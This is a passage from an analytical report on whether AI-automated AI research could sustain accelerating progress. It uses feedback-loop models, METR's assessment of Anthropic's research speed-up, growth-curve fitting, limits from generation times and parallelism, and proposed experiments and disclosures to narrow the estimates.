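The new condition also applies while people still do much of the research, and it doesn't require a value for σ, because any shortage of compute for experiments shows up as research effort responding less to capability. But the responses can change as AI improves, so a loop gain above 1 today might not last.

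### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. They set r to 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last link, from algorithmic efficiency to capability, they assume that doubling efficiency raises a model's ECI score as much as doubling its training compute does, which is about 4.5 points, or an elasticity of 6.5.

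They have almost no evidence on the middle link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. With the other two links at 1 and 6.5, the loop gain is above 1 if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

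A rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but in April 2026 Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain. If research effort rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added ln 4 / 16, or about 9%, and the loop gain would be 0.56 (own calculation).

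### The calibration as a range

Published growth rates are consistent with any r from 0.34 to 3.3. Over that range, the same fourfold gain implies a loop gain between 0.19 and 1.9. The table also covers different assumed increases in research effort over the 16 points (own calculation).

| Rise in research effort | Loop gain if r = 0.34 | Loop gain if r = 1 | Loop gain if r = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
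| 1.8-fold | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| 2-fold | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| 2.8-fold | 0.14 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| 4-fold | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.9 |

In the bottom row, the loop sustains itself if r is above about 1.8. With growth in both staff and compute included, only the highest estimate of efficiency growth, tenfold a year, makes r that large. Using that estimate may also count AI's help twice. If AI systems contributed to the tenfold growth, dividing it by the growth of staff and compute alone makes r too high, and the fourfold gain then adds AI's contribution again.

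The top row assumes that AI quadrupled researchers' output but labour has a weight of only 41% in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that speeding up human tasks raises research output by less than the speed-up, because labour is only one input. With this correction, the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration at any r in the range.

The fourfold figure is also probably too high. On one possible interpretation, AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes this interpretation and calls a gain that large very unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. If research effort rose less than 2.1-fold, the average loop gain over the period was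 below 1 for every r in the range (own calculation).

But 9% is an average, and the latest points may have added more than the early ones. If the benefit per point rose steadily from zero and the total was still fourfold, the last point added about 17%, enough to pass the 15% threshold when r is 1 (own calculation). Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit is probably rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

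They also suggest estimating the middle link from spending. Epoch AI research from 2023 implies that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI system. If companies spend efficiently, the rise in research effort per point equals this figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. That share is still unpublished. With r at 1 and the higher figure of 30%, the loop sustains itself if the share is at least 51%. With the lower figure, no share is large enough. If r is 3.3, the share must be at least 16% with the higher figure or 31% with the lower (own calculation).

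The 6.5 is uncertain too. It comes from the effect of compute, and some algorithms may add less capability when training compute stops growing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR saw much more evidence than outside researchers normally do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, until the end of October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

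The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reader who sees only the confidence interval might rule out a very small acceleration too quickly.

Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the public models alone. The unreleased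 models make that explanation much less plausible.

METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. With progress at 1.9 times its old rate, this would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.7 times. Across the range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, AI alone would have raised it to between 1.1 and 2.5 times (own calculation). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

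Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers advance faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which are among the inputs needed to calculate the loop gain. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

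Anthropic's own public estimate in August was slightly lower. The company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR used data from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

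Measurement is getting harder as models improve. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in its August assessment because models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with public models. The benchmarks behind METR's estimate also cover well-specified tasks, so progress on less structured work could have a different pace.

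### What doubled progress implies about research labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so if the growth of training compute hasn't changed, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

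Labour is only one input to software research. If labour and experiments have equal weight and σ is 1, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up, so speeding up software 2 to 3 times requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times because researchers have also used up easy ideas faster during months of accelerated progress. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

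The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation implicitly assumes that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, making software improve two to three times as fast would require 16 to 81 times as much labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find (own calculation). In that case, the staff's estimate could be far too low, or the acceleration could be smaller than METR thinks. Past growth doesn't determine λ, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

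### Why faster progress need not be self-sustaining

In the year that METR studied, Anthropic's inputs from outside the loop were still growing. METR found that training compute had not grown *faster* than before, but it had still grown. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if that growth stopped.

A weak loop can amplify the effect of growing inputs without being able to replace them. Suppose extra staff and chips alone would make research effort grow at a rate h, and G is the loop gain. AI's contribution adds m·g_A to the growth of effort, and under balanced growth g_A = r·g_R. Therefore:

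g_A = r·(h + m·g_A), and so g_A = r·h/(1 − G)

Without the loop, efficiency would grow at a rate of r·h. A loop gain of 0.5 doubles that long-run rate, and a gain of 0.67 triples it. In both cases, progress would eventually slow if staff and compute stopped growing. Cotra derives a software speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, which could come from a loop gain of 0.6 to 0.67 (this report's calculation).

When the loop gain G is below 1, the formula gives the eventual growth rate, which progress may not reach within a year. Introducing capable AI agents also suddenly increases a company's research effort, which can push progress above its long-run rate for a while. A loop gain above 1 could produce the same doubling in its first year, so a single figure for acceleration isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

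If the boost is temporary, we should eventually see it fade. Cotra notes that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the faster pace, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. If staff and experimental compute both triple every year and count equally toward research progress, the productivity gain from AI would have to grow 27- to 81-fold over a year for software to keep improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before (own calculation).

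Anthropic employees reported a fourfold gain in April, and informal estimates in November put it at about 12-fold. If these figures are accurate, the gain tripled in seven months, a rate of about 6.6-fold a year. That is fast enough to keep software improving at about 1.9 times its old rate, but not at 2.5 times (own calculation). If the gain grows more slowly than required, progress will slow, though only gradually if β is small. Cotra thinks the gain could instead keep compounding, and a simple extrapolation in the essay reaches superintelligence within a year.

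Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires AI to have plausibly doubled the earlier pace. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Such a speedup would be a major change whether or not the loop gain is above 1, but it would not show that progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

### The companies' own measures

Company figures clearly show that researchers rely much more on AI than they did a year ago, but they are weaker evidence of how much research gets done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

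In a July note, METR (2026) calculated how much more productive researchers would be with eight times as much code, if the new code were as good as the old. If they previously spent half their time coding and σ between coding and other work is 1, they become 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. Other standard assumptions also gave more than a twofold gain. But if only half the extra productivity in coding is real, so that useful code rose fourfold, the same formula gives an exactly twofold gain (own calculation).

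Experiments that would measure the gain more directly have become harder to run. METR (2026) found that keen AI users were reluctant to take part and that some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it difficult to record how long each task took.

Spending has risen quickly too. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI figures for the 10% of its researchers who used AI most. Their use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 per researcher per day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. At that rate, each would use about $1.75 million worth over 250 working days (own calculation). If OpenAI spends efficiently, its researchers must be getting a lot of value from AI, but a sevenfold rise in spending may produce much less than seven times as many discoveries.

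In July 2026, METR researchers introduced a measure called the *expenditure horizon* and applied it to agents optimising NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The agents gained much more from early spending than from later spending. Cunningham and colleagues count such diminishing returns among the best arguments against acceleration. If agents quickly run out of improvements they can find, running them for longer adds little research effort, although a more capable model might find improvements that earlier ones missed.

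AI might also accelerate only some parts of model training. Suppose two processes each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for that process to zero, total efficiency only doubles (own calculation from Cunningham and colleagues' model). Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", because progress speeds up for a while and then stalls unless AI can also improve the other process.

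Anthropic has tried to measure judgement as well as volume. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Better decisions could make each experiment more useful, which would help when compute is scarce. But the test doesn't measure how much faster research becomes as a result.

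Revenue growth can appear to accelerate even when no company is growing faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. For example, if one company starts with 80% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts with 20% and grows tenfold, total growth rises from 4.8-fold in the first year to 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third (own calculation).

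Higher revenue can still speed up AI progress by paying for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in a larger model, in which the software and economic feedback loops together can sustain acceleration even if the software loop alone cannot. Such acceleration would not count as self-sustaining here, because it requires computing power to grow, and building chips and data centres takes time.

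### The case that the loop is far too weak

Using Cunningham and colleagues' model, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2. An r of 1, a labour weight of 41% and a two- to fourfold gain in researchers' productivity give a similar range of 0.12 to 0.23 (own calculation). Naam's estimate is therefore consistent with the evidence behind the original calibration, but near the bottom of the range.

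Naam also argues that AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that impressive benchmark results translate into much smaller gains in practice. Each advance takes more resources than the last, so companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace. Cotra describes the same problem but expects AI's contribution to grow quickly enough to overcome it, at least for a while.

Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's November estimate is still far from a runaway, but it fits poorly with a loop gain of only 0.1 to 0.2. That gain would make software progress 11% to 25% faster in the long run, whereas Cotra infers that it is now two to three times as fast. A gain that low could be consistent with METR's estimate if much of the acceleration is temporary or if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range. If overall progress were only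 1.1 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would be making software progress about 16% faster, assuming that software and training compute normally contribute equally (own calculation).

Patel has a different reason to expect a stronger loop. AI has recently solved many well-defined problems in mathematics, including a Millennium Prize problem, without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. This limitation may matter less in AI research, because companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better. Researchers can test many methods against those goals, so AI could achieve a lot through persistence and combining known ideas. But the tests still use compute, and a method that works in a small test may fail in a large one.

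METR's interviews give some support to each side. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But according to Bot Mutiny's summary, AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting it might soon do so. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the estimate of the loop's strength needs better data.

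## Can any data settle what happens far beyond current experience?

No data can show whether AI progress would keep accelerating indefinitely, because that depends on how research works at levels of efficiency nobody has reached. Data can still narrow the range of plausible answers to more limited questions, such as whether progress will become ten times faster.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of extrapolating too far. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but a month before that date the population was not approaching infinity.

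### Three curves that fit the same record

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 is compatible with many curves. Let t be the number of years since 2019. Three curves that start at 1 and reach about 700 after seven years are:

- Exponential: A = 700^(t/7). Efficiency grows 2.5-fold every year.
- Double exponential: A = exp[7.08·(e^(0.0936t) − 1)]. The growth rate itself rises by about 10% a year.
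- Hyperbola: A = (1 − t/14.56)^(−10). The growth rate is proportional to A^0.1, as in the law of motion with λ − β = 0.1 and research effort proportional to efficiency.

The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its 2019 level (own calculation).

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 2023 | 42 | 25 | 25 |
| 2026 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
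| 2028 | 4,500 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| 2030 | 30,000 | 340,000 | 1.3 million |
| 2032 | 190,000 | 20 million | 4.9 billion |
| 2034 | 1.2 million | 2.8 billion | Infinite since 2033 |

Up to 2026, the exponential is never more than 1.7 times as high as the hyperbola. Suppose researchers had one estimate for each year from 2019 to 2026, each within a factor of two of the truth 95% of the time. If the hyperbola were correct, the bend in the data would typically be only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, too small to count as significant. The hyperbola reaches infinity in 2033 and the double exponential never does, but the two stay within 3% of each other for the whole seven years, so telling them apart would take more than 2,000 such estimates (own calculation).

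A good fit to past data does not settle what happens later either. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) challenges METR's conclusion that time horizons, the length of the software tasks AI can complete, have grown exponentially. METR's exponential had an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and it fitted substantially better than the linear and hyperbolic curves METR tried. But an exponential fitted to yearly points from the hyperbola above would have an R² of 0.99 (own calculation). METR's comparison is evidence against the hyperbola it tested, but it can't exclude every hyperbola, because those with an exponent close enough to zero are practically identical to an exponential over any finite record.

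The measurements depend on a statistical model too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's data in several ways and finds an alternative that predicts more accurately than METR's baseline which tasks AI systems complete.

Li and colleagues calculate how much evidence an ideal observer would need. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the initial pace, and only has to choose between a steady pace and one particular acceleration. For a 5% risk of error either way, the number of improvements needed is approximately:

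n ≈ 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

Here ℓ is the amount that each improvement adds to the logarithm of the pace. With Chan and colleagues' value of 0.39 for λ − β, the observer needs about 130 improvements if each raises efficiency by 1%. In the model, efficiency then becomes infinite ten months later, on average. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs about eight, but they take so long to arrive that about two months are left (own calculation from Li and colleagues' formulas). Real observers know neither the initial pace nor the form of the acceleration, so they would need more evidence.

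### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what makes a growth curve reach infinity. Let f(A) be the rate of discovery when efficiency is A. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by f(A), so adding up these times gives the total:

time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from today's A to infinity

If the total time is finite, A becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens when f(A) is A raised to any power above 1, which is why the usual models treat every acceleration as leading to infinity. When f(A) = A·log A, growth also accelerates forever, as a double exponential, but the total time is infinite, so A stays finite at every date.

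Ord gives a plausible way to get this form. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit slightly from each other's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the same form, partly because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world.

The two forms can give similar predictions for a long time. As A rises from a thousand to a million, A^0.1 and log A both double, so both models predict that the growth rate doubles. As A rises from a million to a trillion, A^0.1 quadruples but log A only doubles again (own calculation). Even perfect measurements of the growth rate at a thousand and at a million would not show whether it will quadruple or double by a trillion.

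Ord concludes that returns over a finite period cannot confirm or rule out growth to infinity without a strong assumption about the form of f. High returns later can outweigh low returns over an earlier range, and vice versa. Ord still treats accelerating returns as limited evidence for an explosion.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

These equations assume that each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to find the improvement, build it into a system and start using that system. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. It ranges from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for a better way of pretraining, to decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology.

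If the generation time is fixed, efficiency cannot become infinite by any finite date, because only a finite number of generations fit into the available time and each adds a finite amount. This holds even if every generation squares the efficiency of the last, though growth would then be extremely fast.

Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers design faster chips and then run on them. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, all the doublings together take four years. It is not enough for generation times to shrink towards zero. If they were 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, their total would grow without limit. The gain per generation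 matters surprisingly little and can even shrink, provided that the gains together have no upper limit.

A falling doubling time is weak evidence that growth is heading to infinity, because doubling time also falls when each generation brings a larger gain, even if generations stay the same length.

Suppose a generation takes three months at first, each takes 10% less time than the last, and each raises efficiency by 10%. If this continued forever, infinitely many generations would fit into 30 months. Now suppose no generation can take less than a week. The trend would be the same for about 28 months, so no one could detect the minimum from data collected in that period. Growth would then settle at 142-fold a year, compared with about 1.5-fold at the start (own calculation). Ord considers some minimum very likely, because even a highly automated company has to wait for certain steps.

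Li and colleagues get a similar result by adding a fixed delay to the law of motion. With r above 1, efficiency never becomes infinite, but in the long run its logarithm is multiplied by r during each delay. If r were 1.39 and the delay three months, the logarithm would eventually grow about 3.7-fold a year (own calculation). The long-run pace depends on r and the delay, not on the separate sizes of λ and β. Those sizes still affect the early years, which people most want to forecast.

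Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the delay as a development cycle and finds a comparable speed limit. However much research a company does, the effect of a small improvement can be multiplied only once per cycle, by a factor that measures the strength of the loop. Near the threshold, this amplification starts so slowly that it may be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

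### When software, hardware and the economy feed one another

Software is only one of the technologies that AI could improve. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models a network in which progress in each of software, hardware and the wider economy adds to research in the others. These effects can be written as a matrix, a table of numbers with a row and a column for each technology. Each number is the percentage by which one technology eventually improves when another improves by 1%. In the model, growth is explosive if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is above 1.

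The eigenvalue shows whether a round of improvements, after passing through the whole network, produces a larger or smaller next round. Suppose the network contains only software and chips, and 1% more AI labour from either one raises software research effort by 0.5% and chip research effort by 0.1%. With an r of 1.2 for software and 5 for chips, software improves by 0.6% and chips by 0.5%. Together they supply 1.1% more AI labour, so the eigenvalue is 1.1 and the next round is larger. The eigenvalue would be 0.6 for software alone and 0.5 for chips alone, so neither could sustain acceleration by itself (own calculation with illustrative responses).

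The economy adds more links, because higher output pays for more chips and research. If the other numbers stay the same, adding links that help can only raise the eigenvalue. A software loop strong enough to cause explosive growth by itself would therefore still do so in the larger network, and a weaker loop might do so in combination with the other links.

Researchers have estimated r for software, for chips (about 5 to 7) and for the economy (about 0.3), although the software estimates vary widely. How strongly research effort responds depends on how much of the work in each field AI can do, which nobody can measure for systems that do not exist yet. In the example, if better AI raised chip research by 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the eigenvalue would be 0.85 and growth would not be explosive (own calculation). Chan and colleagues report the paper's finding that sufficiently fast automation of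 both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite bottlenecks. They add that no empirical data show which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

The test also says little about dates. Because chip factories take years to build, an eigenvalue above 1 could describe a slow acceleration.

Burtsev applies the same kind of test to companies that learn from each other. Suppose two equal companies each have a loop strength of 0.8, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but the pair has an eigenvalue of 1.1 (own calculation). A measurement inside one company could therefore give the wrong answer for the industry.

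### How many researchers can work at once

The law of motion also puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No matter how many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to design changes, make them, test them and then start again.

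Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, which includes tools for dividing up work and combining the results. One limit is that some computations have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments side by side but do not shorten each one. Another is that researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work.

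AIs that do research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. Trammell expects this could raise the ceiling a great deal when AI takes over research. But copies also tend to have the same blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

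The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it rises even more slowly, automation speeds up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In a simple version of the model, research effort cannot exceed a ceiling proportional to A^φ, where φ (phi) is below 1. Once the ceiling limits effort, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φλ − β), so progress accelerates only if φ is greater than 1/r, which is 0.72 when r is 1.39 (own calculation). Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than any limit on using them together. If so, the ceiling has rarely affected past growth, and the record contains almost no information about φ.

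This means the historical evidence can rule out an explosion but can't confirm one. Trammell's model still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs if efficiency has grown more slowly than research inputs, but if efficiency has grown faster, an explosion may or may not follow.

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Comparing groups with better and worse coordination tools would show how much those tools raise that limit. The experiment could measure φ over the range it covers, but it could not show whether the same value would hold with a million times as many agents.

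### Physical limits

Even without growth data, we can conclude that r must eventually fall below 1 if the stock of chips is fixed, because algorithmic efficiency cannot rise forever. Davidson and Houlden assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28 arithmetic operations. No algorithm can train it in less than one operation, so efficiency cannot rise more than 10^28-fold, or 93 doublings, beyond that point.

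But that limit is far too distant to help with forecasts. With λ − β at 0.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, all 93 doublings would take less than 19 months (own calculation). Any limit that prevents a dramatic acceleration would have to be much closer, and it is uncertain where the closer limits lie.

Ord lists several possible limits on an intelligence explosion. Even the best possible neural network design may be far worse than some unknown alternative. Silicon chips may be far from the best hardware that physics allows. Training data may leave out knowledge that nobody has written down, and some questions require experiments however intelligent the system is. An explosion could also stall well before any of these limits because of flaws in the AI systems that started it.

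Burtsev shows how such a limit ends an acceleration. As a field nears the limit of its current methods, the difficulty of each further gain grows without bound. Unless AI's help to research also grows without bound, the feedback loop must eventually become too weak to sustain acceleration. A new method could move the limit and start another period of acceleration.

Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything physically impossible happening. Ord points out that the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite if it stops making them, which means it is 100% reliable. METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An infinite time horizon would mean that AI could complete the kinds of task in the benchmark at any length, but it might still be bad at other things.

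### Claims about a finite stretch

Forecasting a limited acceleration requires much weaker assumptions than forecasting what happens in the limit. Suppose that AI does all the research and efficiency initially grows fast enough to double every 4.5 months. The growth rate is proportional to a power of A, as before, but that power can now change as A rises. If the power stays between 0.2 and 0.6 until progress is ten times faster, the tenfold speed-up takes between about 10 and 29 months (own calculation), however the power moves within that range and whatever happens to efficiency afterwards.

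The band from 0.2 to 0.6 for the power is an assumption, but later data can contradict it. For progress to become ten times faster, efficiency has to rise about 46-fold at the top of the band and 100,000-fold at the bottom, which is well beyond the 700-fold rise since 2019. Each further rise in efficiency would show whether the power had stayed within the band so far. By contrast, a claim that growth will reach infinity depends on every level of efficiency above the highest one observed, so some of that range is always untested.

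The three curves in the table show the same difference. By 2028, the exponential and the hyperbola differ by more than a factor of three, so a few more years of data could rule one of them out. But curves similar to the remaining one would fit the data just as well and have different limits.

The average of a forecast can depend on assumptions about the limit. Li and colleagues take a prior for r that matches one of Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals, 0.73 to 2.09, and calculate the time until efficiency becomes infinite. The probability that r is above 1 is 74%. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, and there is a 7% chance that the wait exceeds ten years. The average wait is infinite, because the prior allows values of r so close to 1 that efficiency would take extremely long to become infinite. No finite record could rule out every such value if the true r were 1 or slightly more.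 The median and the 7% also depend on the prior, but they are finite, and better data on r would change them.

Ord stresses that progress can be dangerous without heading to infinity. If AI research ran steadily at ten times its human pace, each year would bring a decade of progress.

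## What evidence would narrow the range, and how can one decide before it arrives?

Better data could narrow the range for a limited acceleration, but each kind of data would help estimate only some of the parameters. AI companies would have to provide most of the data.

| Evidence | What it would narrow | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency, and therefore r | How much progress depends on larger training runs |
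| Spending on staff, experiments and AI labour | Growth of research effort (and therefore r), and labour's weight | λ and β separately |
| Random allocation of staff and compute to research teams | σ and λ | Whether the same values hold with millions of AI researchers |
| Trials with models of different capability | The loop gain | Whether the gain keeps rising as models improve |

A source that gives a wide range can still be useful. Manski gives an example in which data from three doctors put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three, it must lie between 50% and 60%. The two widest ranges set both limits, and the narrowest adds nothing. In the same way, we would learn more about takeoff from a rough study that only showed σ to be above 1 than from a precise one that put it between 0.9 and 1.1.

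### Records that companies already hold

Estimating algorithmic efficiency requires figures for training compute, but in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they use for pretraining, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to disclose the training compute for newer models.

Current estimates of efficiency growth across the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If new data showed that it was fivefold, r for labour and compute together would narrow from 1.08–2.33 to 1.39–1.63, using the earlier growth rates for staff and chips. For labour alone, r would be about 0.6 if labour's weight in research effort is 41%, but less than 0.4 if it is 25% (own calculation). Narrowing the estimate for labour alone further requires data on spending.

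Companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes, so reporting compute's share of it would be easy. Reporting how compute is split between training, experiments and AI labour is more sensitive, because it shows competitors how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could reveal less by publishing its total research spending and an index of the prices it pays. If spending triples in a year while prices fall by a tenth, research effort has grown 3.3-fold (own calculation). The company would have to build the index itself, since no standard one fits a mix of rapidly falling compute prices and wages that do not fall. If a better AI model is sold at the same price as the old one, the index would also have to count this as a price cut, which requires knowing how much better the new model is at research.

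Neither release would show how much progress would continue if the stock of chips stayed fixed. To find that out, Cunningham and colleagues want efficiency measured at several scales of training, which may mean training models that a company would never sell.

### Experiments on researchers and compute

Ho and Whitfill think analysts have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and propose three experiments. The first would measure how much software progress comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms, by varying each while holding the other fixed. If most progress came from data, they would consider a software explosion less likely. The second would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much they discover. The third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do,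 a shortage of compute matters less, but testing this at the largest scale requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour as well as compute, giving some teams more labour, some more compute, some both, and some neither. If σ is 1, the effect of increasing both inputs equals the two separate effects multiplied together. If σ is below 1, the combined effect is larger than this product, because each input is worth more when the other is plentiful.

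An experiment would need far fewer teams if it increased the inputs by more. Suppose that luck and talent typically change a team's output by a factor of about 1.6, that λ is 1 and that compute has a weight of 59%. An experiment that doubled the inputs would then need about 2,400 teams for an 80% chance of telling a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1, while one that increased them tenfold would need about 28 (own calculation).

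A company is unlikely to hire ten times as many people for half of those teams, but it could give them ten times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues therefore propose AI labour as a cheaper substitute, and it is also the kind that would grow in a takeoff. But today's agents may be a poor guide to later ones. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If more agents add little because they all run out of ideas, an analyst could mistake this weakness for a low σ. Teams in the same company also learn from each other, which would make the groups harder to compare.

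The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In principle, the three answers determine λ, σ and the weight on compute. Suppose a manager expects 20% more progress from doubling researchers, 35% more from doubling compute and 70% more from doubling both. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is, so 2^λ = 1.7 and λ is about 0.77. The two separate effects multiply to 1.62, which is less than 1.7, so σ is below 1, at about 0.64. But if the manager had answered 60% for doubling both, σ would be about 1.2 (own calculation). Few managers could defend one of those answers over the other. A survey might still give useful estimates of λ, which only falls from 0.77 to 0.68.

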